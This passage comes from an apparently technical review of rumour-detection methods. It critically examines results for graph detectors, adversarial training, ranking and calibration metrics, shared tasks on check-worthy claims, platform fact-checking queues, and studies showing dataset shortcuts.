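The sufficiency loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{su}}$, contrasts the two informative samples with informative samples from other threads. It resembles the contrastive formula above, except that the matching pair does not appear in the denominator. The independence loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$, has exactly that form, with complements in place of other threads, so it pushes informative and uninformative samples apart. The losses are named after the statistical principles that the selected posts should be sufficient to predict the label and that, given those posts, the label should be independent of the rest. But neither contrastive loss uses the label. Both favour selecting posts that identify a thread, and only the cross-entropy, which also weights posts by their scores, connects the selection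 to rumours.

The table gives accuracy from random five-part splits. Weibo21 is a Chinese collection covering nine topics, and the PolitiFact set here has only 314 articles.

| Dataset | Bi-GCN | Best earlier method | RumorGuard without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{su}}$ | RumorGuard without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ | RumorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 83.72% | 87.77% | 86.55% | 87.84% | 88.31% |
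| Twitter16 | 83.19% | 87.36% | 86.26% | 87.49% | 88.22% |
| Weibo16 | 89.58% | 94.38% | 95.05% | 95.46% | 95.58% |
| Weibo21 | 80.54% | 86.23% | 85.85% | 86.97% | 87.11% |
| PolitiFact | 87.90% | 89.49% | 82.20% | 82.20% | 92.04% |

RumorGuard has the highest accuracy on every dataset, but its lead on Twitter15 is 0.54 points, or eight of 1,490 tweets. The independence loss adds less than one point on every dataset except PolitiFact. On PolitiFact, removing either of the two extra losses lowers accuracy by almost ten points, to the same figure, which is well below that of plain Bi-GCN. A detector with one extra loss should not normally do worse than one with neither, so the full design may be unstable on small datasets, or the figures may contain an error.

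The Bi-GCN scores used for comparison with RumorGuard are also low. Cui and Jia obtained 94.2% with Bi-GCN on Weibo16, and Bian and colleagues originally reported 96.1%, which is higher than RumorGuard's score. The studies use different splits and text features, but much of RumorGuard's six-point lead over Bi-GCN may come from how well each team ran the older method.

The only test with changed data is early detection, in which the detectors receive the source post and the comments that had arrived by a deadline. All of them score fairly low with the post alone and improve as comments accumulate. On Twitter16, RAGCL and two other methods decline slightly after 12 hours, while RumorGuard stays level and leads at every deadline. This is evidence that RumorGuard is robust to missing and irrelevant comments. There is no test on later rumours or on another dataset, so "invariant" means invariant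 across different samples of replies from the same thread.

### Training against small changes

Adversarial training prepares a detector for inputs that someone has altered to fool it. For each training example it looks for the small change that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered example:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert r\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta,\,x+r,\,y)\Big], \qquad r \approx \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}, \quad g = \nabla_x\mathcal{L}(\theta,x,y)$$

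$\theta$ stands for the detector's weights, $x$ for an input vector, $r$ for the change and $\epsilon$ for its maximum size. Finding the worst change exactly is hard, so the second formula approximates it with a step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction $g$ in which the loss rises fastest. If only message A's own state can change, and by at most 0.1, the worst change lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4. A's score then falls from 0.60 to 0.55, and its loss rises from 0.51 to 0.60.

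*HAT4RD*, by Ni and colleagues, applies adversarial training to word vectors and again to the vectors of whole posts, then adds the resulting parameter updates to the ordinary one. Its motivating example is a PHEME tweet that cites the police on shots fired at three places in Ottawa. When Ni and colleagues reworded the tweet, BERT's confidence that it was a rumour fell from 0.85 to 0.47. But the rewording also changed the source from the police to a government report, which could reasonably make the claim look more verified. The paper reports better scores than earlier methods on two versions of PHEME and on Weibo16, and robustness to several kinds of attack.

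The objective rewards scores that stay stable near the training messages. A small change to a vector usually does not correspond to any real sentence, and a real rewording may move the vector much further than $\epsilon$. A rumour on a new subject will almost certainly lie beyond that distance. *HAT4RD* also does not alter the reply structure during training, so it does not directly protect against people who add supportive comments or create accounts to repost a message. The method assumes that small changes never alter the correct label, although adding the single word "not" can reverse a claim.

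Sun and colleagues' 2022 graph detector, GACL, combines adversarial training with a contrastive loss on untyped reply trees. In *RumorGuard*'s comparison, it beat Bi-GCN by 3.2 points on Twitter15 and 4.6 on Weibo16. When Cui and Jia ran both detectors for their study of unlabelled threads, GACL led by 0.2 points on Twitter15 and trailed by 0.4 on Weibo16.

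## From scores to a ranked list of suspicious messages

To make a review list, software sorts messages by suspiciousness score, highest first. Message A from the worked example (0.60) goes above message B (0.45), and moderators work down the list until their time runs out. The platform can use a cut-off to decide which messages to send to reviewers or remove. A top-$k$ cut-off selects the first $k$ messages, while a score threshold selects every message that scores above, say, 0.8.

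With a score threshold, reviewers can get hundreds of messages during a breaking news event and none the next day. A top-$k$ cut-off keeps the workload constant, which suits a team with a fixed number of hours, but the score needed to get onto the list changes from day to day. This makes it a bad rule for automatic removal, because a platform that always removed the top 30 messages would remove 30 even on a day without rumours.

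A message's rank depends on other messages' scores as well as its own. In a fixed list, one message can rise only if another falls. If 37 higher-scoring messages arrive, a message can drop from 3rd to 40th place with no change in its score, so a lower rank doesn't show that a message has become less suspicious. Deliberate changes in interactions can also shift a message's rank.

### Weighting by likely reach

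A doubtful claim that ten people will see matters less than one that a million will see. A simple way to include this is to sort by the product

$$q_i = p_i \times v_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that message $i$ is a rumour and $v_i$ is the number of further views it is likely to get. The product is the expected number of views that go to a rumour. If A is due 2,000 more views and B 10,000, A gets $0.60 \times 2{,}000 = 1{,}200$ and B gets 4,500, so B moves to the top. Future views are the right quantity because a check cannot undo past ones, but someone has to forecast them.

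Some designers may prefer to reduce the effect of reach by taking its logarithm. With base-10 logarithms, A gets $0.60 \times 3.30 = 1.98$ and B gets $0.45 \times 4 = 1.80$, so A ranks first again. The data do not determine which formula is better. Weighting by raw views tends to keep rumours in small communities off the list, even when they do serious local harm.

Reach is also useful in its own right. *RumorLens* (Resnick, Carton and colleagues, 2014) describes tools that help journalists find new rumours on Twitter and estimate how many people saw each rumour and how many saw its correction. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024) presents a prototype for fact-checkers that separately predicts whether a claim is verifiable, likely false, likely harmful and of public interest. Users weight each prediction with a slider, and the list reorders as they do, so two fact-checkers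 with different priorities can get different lists from the same predictions.

### Measuring the quality of an order

Accuracy and F1 describe decisions at one cut-off and take no account of order. Precision at $k$ (P@$k$) is the share of the top $k$ items that are relevant, which here means that they are rumours. Average precision (AP) takes the precision at each position where a rumour appears and averages these values over all $R$ rumours:

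$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k} \text{P@}k \cdot rel_k$$

Here $rel_k$ is 1 if the item in position $k$ is a rumour and 0 if not. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP over several lists, such as one per topic.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives each position a discount that grows down the list, then divides by the best total that any order could reach:

$$\text{DCG@}n = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2^{rel_i}-1}{\log_2(1+i)}, \qquad \text{NDCG@}n = \frac{\text{DCG@}n}{\text{ideal DCG@}n}$$

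With yes-or-no relevance, $2^{rel_i}-1$ is 1 or 0. Relevance can also be graded, so that a dangerous rumour counts for more than a trivial one.

In a list of five messages with relevance 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, the first rumour contributes $1/\log_2 2 = 1$ and the second, in third place, contributes $1/\log_2 4 = 0.5$, for a total of 1.5. The ideal order puts both rumours first and scores $1 + 1/\log_2 3 = 1.631$, so NDCG is $1.5/1.631 = 0.92$. AP is the mean of the precision at the first rumour (1) and at the second (0.67), which is 0.83.

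| Relevance, top to bottom | P@3 | P@5 | AP | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

P@5 is the same for all three lists, which is fair if a team always reads five messages. AP and NDCG are higher when rumours appear earlier in the list, which matters when reviewers may stop at any point.

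AP and NDCG also depend on how many rumours exist outside the list. If the stream held ten rumours and the top five contained only these two, the first list would have an AP of 0.17 and an NDCG at 5 of 0.51. The total is known for a labelled dataset but not for a live stream, where a platform can measure P@$k$ by reviewing the top $k$ messages but cannot compute AP without searching the rest.

Papers also compute "MAP" in different ways. *Check-worthy Claim Detection across Topics for Automated Fact-checking* (2022) averages over the two classes (claims worth checking and claims not worth checking) instead of over lists. A random order then scores about 0.5 whatever the base rate, because the low value for the rare class is offset by the high value for the common one.

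### What a low base rate does to precision

Suppose a detector finds 90% of rumours and wrongly flags 10% of everything else. In 10,000 messages of which half are rumours, it flags 4,500 rumours and 500 other messages, so its precision is 90%. If only 1% are rumours, it flags 90 of the 100 rumours and 990 of the 9,900 other messages. Its precision is then $90/1{,}080$, or about 8%, although the detector has not changed. In general,

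$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F},$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate, $R$ is recall and $F$ is the share of non-rumours that the detector flags.

| Base rate | Precision of the same detector |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in Weibo16 | 90% |
| 34%, as in the five-event PHEME | 82% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

To reach even 50% precision at a base rate of 1%, with recall unchanged, the detector must wrongly flag no more than 0.9% of ordinary messages. Tests on balanced datasets provide little evidence of whether a detector can do that. Twitter15, for example, has about 370 non-rumours, and 0.9% of those is about three messages.

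A short list can be much more precise than 8%, because the most confident predictions are usually the most reliable. Suppose the detector's outputs before the sigmoid follow two bell curves of equal width, one for rumours and one for other messages, spaced to give the 90% and 10% above. Then about 24 of the 30 highest-scoring messages in 10,000 would be rumours, a precision at 30 of roughly 0.8. The team would not see the other 76 rumours, which would rank lower.

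Real scores may well produce a worse ranking than this example. If a network has learned to treat some harmless feature as a marker of rumours, ordinary messages with that feature can fill the top places. The AUC can miss this problem because it averages over all pairs of a rumour and a non-rumour, and the top 30 messages appear in very few of them. For the detector in this example, it would be about 0.965 at every base rate. P@$k$ on a stream with a realistic share of rumours is a more useful test, but the papers in the previous sections rarely report it.

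### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about 80% of the messages scored near 0.8 are rumours. A detector can rank messages well even if its probabilities are badly wrong, because P@$k$, AP, NDCG and AUC depend only on the order of the scores. For example, squaring every score changes 0.60 to 0.36 and 0.45 to about 0.20, but A still ranks above B and all four metrics stay the same.

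A common source of bad probabilities is training at one base rate and working at another. If rumours and ordinary messages each look the same as before and only their proportions change, the odds need a single correction:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here $p$ is the original score, $p'$ is the corrected score, and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the base rates in training and in use. For a calibrated detector trained on balanced data, a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. In a stream with 1% rumours, the corrected odds are $9 \times 0.0101 = 0.091$, a probability of about 8%. A message would need a score of 0.99 to have a 50% chance of being a rumour. Message A's 0.60 becomes 1.5%.

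Sorting messages by score alone does not require calibrated probabilities, but combining the scores with another quantity, such as expected views, does. The class weighting described earlier, with a factor of 49, turns a true probability of 10% into a score of 0.84 and one of 2% into 0.50. Suppose a message with a 10% probability is expected to get 2,000 more views, and one with a 2% probability 8,000 more. Multiplying views by the true probabilities gives 200 and 160, so the first message ranks higher. Multiplying by the inflated scores gives 1,680 and 4,000, which reverses the order.

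A threshold based on the relative harm of each error also needs calibrated probabilities. If missing a rumour is nine times as bad as sending a reviewer a false alarm, reviewing every message with a rumour probability above $1/(1+9) = 0.1$ minimises the expected loss. With uncalibrated scores, the same rule could flag almost every message or almost none.

Applying the same calibration to every message cannot fix errors that differ between groups of messages. If a detector overrates every tweet about one news event, those tweets will displace others that are more likely to be rumours from the list. Training with cross-entropy encourages this error when the event had many rumours in the training data. Calibration also needs recent labelled messages, because scores can change on new data.

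### Early systems: enquiries and credibility

*Enquiring Minds* (Zhao, Resnick and Mei, 2015) ranks groups of tweets from a real Twitter stream by how likely each group is to contain a disputed factual claim. To build the groups, it uses hand-written patterns to find enquiry posts, which question a claim with a phrase such as "is this true?". It then groups similar enquiry posts, extracts the claim they share, and adds other tweets that make the same claim. On a typical day, human judges considered about a third of the top 50 groups to be rumours, so a reviewer would have opened about three groups for every rumour found.

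That is a respectable precision for a stream in which rumours are rare. The method uses the same evidence that a graph detector gets from message–comment links, such as Dev's comment "source?". But it depends on someone questioning the message, so a rumour that every reader believes never enters the list. People also have to keep the patterns up to date.

TweetCred, from Gupta and colleagues, showed a score beside each tweet in a user's timeline. It computed 45 features from the tweet and its author's profile and did not use a graph. Between April and July 2014, 1,127 people used the browser extension, which scored about 5.4 million tweets and returned 82% of scores within six seconds.

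The ranking inside it was weak at the top. NDCG was 0.40 for the first 25 tweets and 0.72 for the first 100. Even a random order would score well above zero, because the calculation gives a "definitely credible" tweet a gain of 31 and an unrelated one a gain of 1. Given the shares of each grade in the training data, a random order would score about 0.37 for the first 25, provided each test list held 25 definitely credible tweets, so the chosen method was barely better than random there.

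Users saw a number from 1 to 7, and many read it as a measure of trust. Of the 1,273 ratings on which people gave feedback, they agreed with 40%, thought 49% too low and 11% too high. Some complained about low scores for friends they trusted. Gupta and colleagues suspected the training grades, because tweets unrelated to a crisis had the lowest ones. In three later crises, tweets about the crisis scored higher than a random sample. The scale therefore mixed credibility with relevance to a crisis, so people misread the scores even where the order among crisis tweets was useful.

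### Shared tasks on claims worth checking

The largest public tests of ranking come from CheckThat!, a yearly competition in which teams build systems for the same data. In its first step, systems rank claims by check-worthiness, meaning how much a claim deserves a fact-checker's time. This overlaps with rumour detection but is not the same. In *Overview of CheckThat! 2020*, Barrón-Cedeño, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) asked annotators of English tweets whether each contained a verifiable claim, how false it appeared, whether the public would care, how harmful it was, and whether a professional should check it. Only the first and last answers determined whether a tweet was labelled check-worthy.

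In 2018, Atanasova, Màrquez and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab*, reported a best MAP of 0.18 for English debates and speeches and 0.15 for Arabic. The 2020 edition had both tweets and debates, and the results are very far apart:

| 2020 task | Items in the test | Share worth checking | Best MAP | MAP of a simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets on COVID-19 | 140 | 43% | 0.81 | 0.58 (word sequences) |
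| Arabic tweets on 12 topics | 6,000 | 27.5% with the training topics included | 0.62 | 0.32 (most popular first) |
| English debates, speeches and interviews | 21,514 sentences | 0.6% | 0.09 | 0.05 (word sequences) |

The base rate probably explains much of the gap between the first and last rows, but the last task also used debate sentences instead of tweets, had only three teams, and took its labels from the sentences PolitiFact's journalists happened to check. The best system placed an average of about 1.2 of these checked sentences in the top 30 of each transcript, compared with about 0.2 for a random draw, so a reader would still have gone through about 25 sentences to find each one the journalists had checked.

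For Arabic tweets, the organisers made P@30 the official measure because they expected a user to check at most 30 claims a week. The best system scored 0.70, about twice the score from sorting by likes and retweets (0.34) or newest first (0.35). Popularity alone is therefore a poor guide to which tweets deserve checking, although this test understates its value because the organisers had already kept only the 500 most popular tweets on each topic.

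*Overview of the CLEF-2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims* (2021) describes a similar ranking task for tweets in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Spanish and Turkish. Recent editions of the lab cover other steps. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) still puts check-worthiness at the start of the fact-checking process and notes that experts have repeatedly stressed its importance, but none of the lab's three tasks tests it. In *Is checkworthiness generalizable?*, Nenno (2024) doubts that the task makes sense in its present form, because people disagree about what "checkworthy" means and its definition varies between datasets.

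### Queues at platforms and fact-checkers

Facebook began paying outside organisations to check posts in December 2016. In *Hard Questions* (2018), it said that the signals used to send them stories included users' reports and comments expressing disbelief, which again resembles a message–comment relation. It also said that a "false" rating cut a story's future views by more than 80% on average. In *Responding to The Guardian* (2018), Facebook said it found stories for checkers mainly through machine learning. Neither account reports the queue's precision.

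In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would end its independent fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. Meta's *How fact-checking works* says that independent checkers continue elsewhere. Meta's *Content fact-checkers prioritize*, updated in March 2025, gives priority to viral falsehoods, baseless hoaxes and provably false claims that are timely, trending and consequential. The order thus depends on reach and consequences as well as falsity. Ratings also differ in their effects. Under *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, Meta generally labels posts rated "Missing Context" without limiting their distribution.

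Dimitriadis, Maitland and Sadeghi (2025) estimated how much the programme missed. They worked for NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites, and sampled posts on Meta's platforms that spread 30 Russian, Chinese and Iranian disinformation narratives. Only 14% of the posts had fact-check labels. The figure reflects the whole process, including the checkers' limited time and the matching of copies to earlier verdicts, so it does not measure how good the ranking was. It also covers only state-backed narratives that NewsGuard's analysts already knew.

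The British charity Full Fact reports that its tools process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday and serve more than 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries. News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI* describes a two-stage system launched in May 2025. Keyword lists first select sentences on chosen topics, and an AI model then ranks the claims by check-worthiness. If each of the 15 journalists who write Full Fact's fact-checks looked at ten claims a day, together they would see about one sentence in 2,000, so the quality of the ranking matters mainly at the top of the list.

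Full Fact also scores potential harm. According to an International Fact-Checking Network newsletter, the score depends on how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act. The approach builds on a model that Africa Check's founder, Cunliffe-Jones (2026), developed in *Fact checking what matters* from evidence on which past falsehoods led to real consequences. Harm scoring may rank a plausible false cure above a wilder claim that nobody would act on. It would also rank an unverified claim that later proves true lower than a rumour detector might, because wrongness is part of the score.

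### Graph detectors in use, and the cost of scale

No platform appears to have published evidence that it uses a relation-typed graph network to order its review queue. Jovanović and Ross (2023), in *Rumour Detection in the Wild*, found little academic research on deployment of any kind and noted that social media companies run their own systems. They built a browser extension around the untyped detector Bi-GCN, trained on Twitter16. When a user clicks on a tweet, the server collects its replies, quotations and reposts, and the network assigns the tweet to one of the four classes but does not rank it against others.

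It answered within six seconds for 90% of 50 test tweets, and took about 14 seconds for a tweet with 1,376 responses. Data collection limited it more than computation did. Twitter allowed 75 requests for quotations every 15 minutes, so at one request per message, gathering the quotations for a stream of 10,000 messages would take about 33 hours. Twitter then began charging $100 a month for this access. These limits, which a platform does not face with its own data, may be why outside researchers seldom test graph detectors on live streams.

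Wen, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Effective and Efficient Rumor Assertion Over Large-Scale Social Networks*, report the computing resources needed for scoring on a larger graph. They use Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts with 1.45 million users, 11.9 million links between them and 8.9 million comments. Their detector, RA-SN, relies on the people who respond to a post rather than on its text.

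A language model first labels each past comment as supporting or opposing its post. RA-SN then estimates how often each user judges correctly, separately for cases where a neighbour's message was true, where it was false, and where the user posted first. With $N^+$ correct and $N^-$ incorrect judgements, the estimate is $(N^+ + 1)/(N^+ + N^- + 2)$, so a user with no history gets 0.5 and one who was right three times out of four gets 0.67. A two-layer graph network adjusts these estimates using the user's neighbours, with a separate weight matrix for each type of behaviour, much as in R-GCN. The adjustment shrinks as a user's history grows, falling to a tenth of its full strength after 99 judgements.

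RA-SN runs the graph network in advance and stores its estimates of users, so it does not have to run the network again for every post. To judge a new post, it looks up the estimates for the people who responded, uses the ten most similar users to fill in estimates for people with little history, and combines the results with what each person said.

| Macro-F1 | Fakeddit | PHEME |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN | 75.3% | 59.7% |
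| GAT (untyped attention) | 91.5% | 65.3% |
| GLAN | 91.7% | 64.8% |
| RA-SN, raw user histories only | 90.8% | 61.8% |
| RA-SN, complete | 92.4% | 64.2% |

On Fakeddit, raw histories alone come within two points of the full detector's accuracy. This is less surprising given that Fakeddit labels posts by the forum they appeared in, so knowing who comments where helps a lot in predicting the label. The test split is by category, not by date, and 61% of all the posts count as rumours. On PHEME, where histories are short, RA-SN is no better than GAT or GLAN. These accuracies are a poor guide to performance on a live queue with few rumours.

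RA-SN can also mark a post "uncertain" instead of classifying it. It does this when the entropy of its two probabilities, $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, exceeds a limit. With base-2 logarithms, a limit of 0.5 means that RA-SN classifies a post only if one of the probabilities is at least about 0.89. When Wen and colleagues raised the limit from 0.4 to 0.7, RA-SN classified more posts and its macro-F1 fell, but it stayed above 92% on Fakeddit.

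All the experiments ran on one PC with 192 GB of main memory and a 96 GB graphics card. Training sampled ten neighbours per user in each layer, so each calculation involves at most 111 users, regardless of the graph's size. Each search for similar users took 1.8 milliseconds on Fakeddit, about six times faster than searching all users, because a tree-shaped index let it skip at least 93% of candidates. A Fakeddit post has 13 comments on average. If each commenter needed a search, the searches for a million posts would take about six and a half hours on that machine, plus the time to collect the comments and label each one with the language model.

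## Tests of whether the graph matters

When researchers remove the graph from a detector, as Yuan and colleagues did with GLAN, the detector also loses the data that came with the graph, such as who reposted each message. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the links themselves help. To find that out, researchers have to scramble either the links or the data and leave the other unchanged.

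### Five graph networks against a plain average

Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, ran both tests on the two parts of *FakeNewsNet*, with 5,464 articles from GossipCop and 314 from PolitiFact, about half of them fake. Each article has its own graph, with the article at the root and the users who reposted or replied to it as the other nodes. The average graph has 58 nodes in GossipCop and 131 in PolitiFact. Every node starts with 768 numbers from BERT, which do not depend on the links.

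They trained five untyped GNNs, including the standard designs GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE. The fourth, GCNFN, runs two attention layers over the graph and joins the result to the article's text vector. The fifth, GNNCL, merges the nodes into fewer and fewer groups until one vector remains. For comparison, they trained a feature-only network, which averages the vectors of all the nodes in a graph and classifies the average with two ordinary layers. It receives the vectors of everyone who responded, but no links. The table gives mean accuracy over ten splits, with 95% margins.

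| Network | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 91.2% ± 1.7 | 70.5% ± 10.7 |
| GAT | 91.5% ± 3.9 | 82.1% ± 4.3 |
| GraphSAGE | 91.7% ± 1.8 | 76.3% ± 8.6 |
| GNNCL | 91.2% ± 6.3 | 80.7% ± 7.8 |
| GCNFN | 96.1% ± 1.6 | 82.7% ± 5.5 |
| Feature-only network | 90.8% ± 3.0 | 74.3% ± 7.4 |

On GossipCop, four of the five GNNs score within one point of the feature-only network. On PolitiFact, the GNNs range from 3.8 points below it to 8.4 points above, but each test split has only about 31 articles, so one article changes the score by about three points.

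Karn and Jensen conclude that the feature-only network usually comes within one or two points of the GNNs. Their table does not support this for GCNFN, which leads by 5.3 points on GossipCop, with error margins that don't overlap. The text of the paper gives different figures for the feature-only network, 93.87% on GossipCop and 80.93% on PolitiFact, which would cut GCNFN's lead to about two points on each dataset. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

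Even the larger lead may not come from the links. GCNFN receives the article's text vector a second time, just before it classifies, while the feature-only network mixes that vector with those of 57 other nodes. Copies of the source message's vector also helped Bi-GCN. A fairer baseline would receive the article's vector separately from the average of the responders' vectors.

### Shuffled features and rewired links

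Karn and Jensen then tested the links and the node features separately. They first rewired the links at random, leaving the node vectors and labels unchanged. Every network they report on stayed above 90% accuracy on GossipCop, and most stayed well above 70% on PolitiFact. They then restored the original links and shuffled the node vectors across the whole dataset, so that each graph kept its shape but received vectors from random articles and users. GAT, GraphSAGE and GCNFN fell sharply on GossipCop, with GAT and GraphSAGE dropping to chance, while GCN and GNNCL stayed at about 80%.

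That 80% is the only sign in these tests that the graphs themselves contain some information. Karn and Jensen suspect that it comes from the size or density of the graphs, which differs between fake and real news. The GCN formula makes this plausible. If 57 people respond directly to an article, the weights on their vectors in the article's update add up to about 5.3, and with 200 people they add up to about 10. GCN's output can therefore reflect the size of the audience even when the vectors are meaningless. In GAT and the averaging version of GraphSAGE, the weights always add up to 1, which hides the audience size. R-GCN's averages hide it too, so R-GCN would probably also fail this test.

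Each article has its own graph, so rewiring presumably keeps the same people and changes only who responded to whom. The feature-only network also averages over the whole audience. These tests therefore show that the shape of the response tree hardly matters on the two datasets, but they do not show that the audience is irrelevant.

To check that GNNs can use structure, the pair generated two classes of artificial graphs. In one class, each node is linked to nearly all the others. In the other, all the other nodes link to a single hub. When the node features also separated the classes, every network was almost perfect, including the feature-only one. When the features were pure noise, the feature-only network could only guess, while the GNNs did much better, with GAT performing best. The GNNs also led when 20% of the features were misleading. The networks can therefore learn from structure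 when it carries a strong signal. But a dense cluster and a star differ far more than the response trees of two news stories do, so the experiment doesn't measure how much signal real trees contain.

### What is left when events are kept apart

Good features can be misleading, because a detector may use them to recognise the dataset. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, traced this problem to three causes in Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME.

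The first shortcut comes from near-duplicate tweets about the same event. Twitter15 has 80 tweets on the death of Paul Walker, all labelled "true", and 78 of them contain the actor's name. Under a random split, a detector can score well on these tweets by learning that "paul walker" means "true".

The second cause is that older collections were merged to balance the classes. In Twitter16, every tweet from one of these collections is labelled "true", and those tweets spread quickly and drew relatively few responses. A graph detector can learn to identify the collection from this pattern of spread. The third cause is labelling by event. One tweet in Twitter15 links to an authentic Reuters photograph related to the downing of flight MH17 but is labelled "false" because a similar claim with a fabricated image was false.

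Wu and Hooi tested eight detectors, four that use how a message spreads and four language models that use only its text. They compared the usual random split with one in which no event appears in both training and test data. For PHEME they drew a balanced sample of 973 posts. All three datasets have four classes, so guessing gives about 25%. They also tested a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, using only the number of responses each message drew and the length of time over which they came.

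| Accuracy | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight detectors, events mixed | 74.0–89.2% | 72.7–90.2% | 58.3–69.2% |
| Eight detectors, events apart | 30.5–42.8% | 28.8–44.3% | 37.3–43.4% |
| Bi-GCN, events apart | 42.8% | 44.3% | 43.4% |
| GLAN, events apart | 38.6% | 33.1% | 38.1% |
| Random forest, events apart | 44.2% | 55.6% | 26.9% |

Bi-GCN was the best of the eight models on all three datasets, ahead of GLAN, the only one with typed relations. On Twitter15, a small classifier that averages the word counts of the message and its comments beat both, scoring 48.7%. It also had a higher macro-F1 than both on Twitter16, but did much worse than either on PHEME. The collapse in performance affected text models as much as graph models, so it reflects the data more than the graph. Still, GLAN's typed graph of messages and users did not prevent it.

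The random forest shows that separating the events does not remove every shortcut. It uses no text or identities, yet it beat all eight detectors on Twitter15 and Twitter16. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, it did little better than guessing. Even the 44% that Bi-GCN kept on Twitter16 may therefore be partly due to the merged collections.

The relation between users and their messages did seem to help. Wu and Hooi added a summary of each publisher's other posts, which a typed graph would capture in its user–message links, to their simple classifiers. Accuracy rose to about 62% on Twitter15 and 65% on Twitter16, roughly 20 points above the best of the eight detectors. They read this as evidence that publishers have a consistent style and credibility. But most publishers in Twitter15 had posts with only one label, so knowing the publisher may reveal which collection a tweet came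 from. The gain on PHEME was only 2.9 points, which is consistent with this explanation.

A tweet's date also helps predict its label. Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021), in *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, trained a random forest on the first three digits of each tweet's ID, which depend on when it was posted. It reached a macro-F1 of 80.1% on Twitter15 and came close to the best published results on Twitter16. The problem is milder on PolitiFact and GossipCop, where the first few digits gave about 77% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Topics, slang and perhaps the set of active users can also indicate when a tweet was posted.

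### Text without a graph

Pelrine and colleagues mainly tested how well ordinary language models do when trained only on the text of tweets. They tried nine models without tuning the training settings and compared the results with the best published scores. The results vary by dataset and task. All scores given here are macro-F1.

On the four classes of Twitter15 and Twitter16, the typed network by Huang and colleagues scored 91.0% and 92.4%, against 83.5% and 84.8% for the best text models. With only the true and false tweets, a text model did better. RoBERTa scored 94.4% and 95.7%, while GCAN, a detector that also uses data on how tweets spread, had scored 82.5% and 75.9%. RoBERTa also beat a detector built on reply graphs by 7 points on PHEME with four classes. On GossipCop, it beat a GNN that had no access to text, 92.8% to 85.0%.

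These comparisons use published scores from other teams' data splits, so differences of a few points mean little. The larger gaps suggest that many graph detectors owed their advantage to weak text baselines. But text models also fail on new events. When Pelrine and colleagues trained nine models on four PHEME events and tested them on the Charlie Hebdo attack, the models scored between 24% and 37% on three classes, while the best earlier method scored 51%.

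*Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* seems to point the other way, with a wide lead for GNNs, but it did not use social links. It joined each text to the two or five most similar texts, so the whole graph came from the wording. The baselines were also unstable. On a collection of COVID-19 posts, the ordinary neural network averaged an F1 of 74.9% with a standard deviation of 32.8 points, compared with 90.5% and 0.8 points for GraphSAGE. A spread that wide usually means that some runs failed outright, in which case the average understates what the simpler network can do.

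### Language models that read the replies

A large language model can read a message and its replies as plain text, which makes it a natural baseline for a graph detector. Most published comparisons use language models that are now far behind the best available, so they are better evidence about the graph detectors' earlier advantage than about any current one.

*Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o classify messages without training on the task. The test data were two versions of PHEME, one with three verdicts and one with non-rumours as a fourth class, and the tweets from Twitter15 and Twitter16 that were still online. The table gives macro-F1.

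| Method | PHEME, three classes | PHEME, four classes | Twitter15 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, better of two inputs | 0.346 | 0.229 | 0.266 |
| GPT-3.5, message only | 0.404 | 0.422 | 0.388 |
| GPT-3.5, message and comments | 0.361 | 0.206 | 0.285 |
| Bi-GCN | 0.639 | 0.707 | 0.754 |
| MSuf | 0.675 | 0.710 | 0.800 |

Adding the comments made GPT-3.5 worse on all three datasets. Bi-GCN easily beat the language models, but it had learned from labelled examples and they had not, so its lead can't be credited to the graph alone. The last row, for the team's own method, MSuf, is more informative. MSuf leaves the older language model GPT-2 unchanged and trains a small addition to it. That addition receives the text of the comments and how much more positive or negative they are than the message, averaged hour by hour. It gets no reply links, yet it matches or beats Bi-GCN except in accuracy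 on four-class PHEME, where Bi-GCN is slightly ahead. On these data, the timing and tone of replies seem at least as useful as the links between them.

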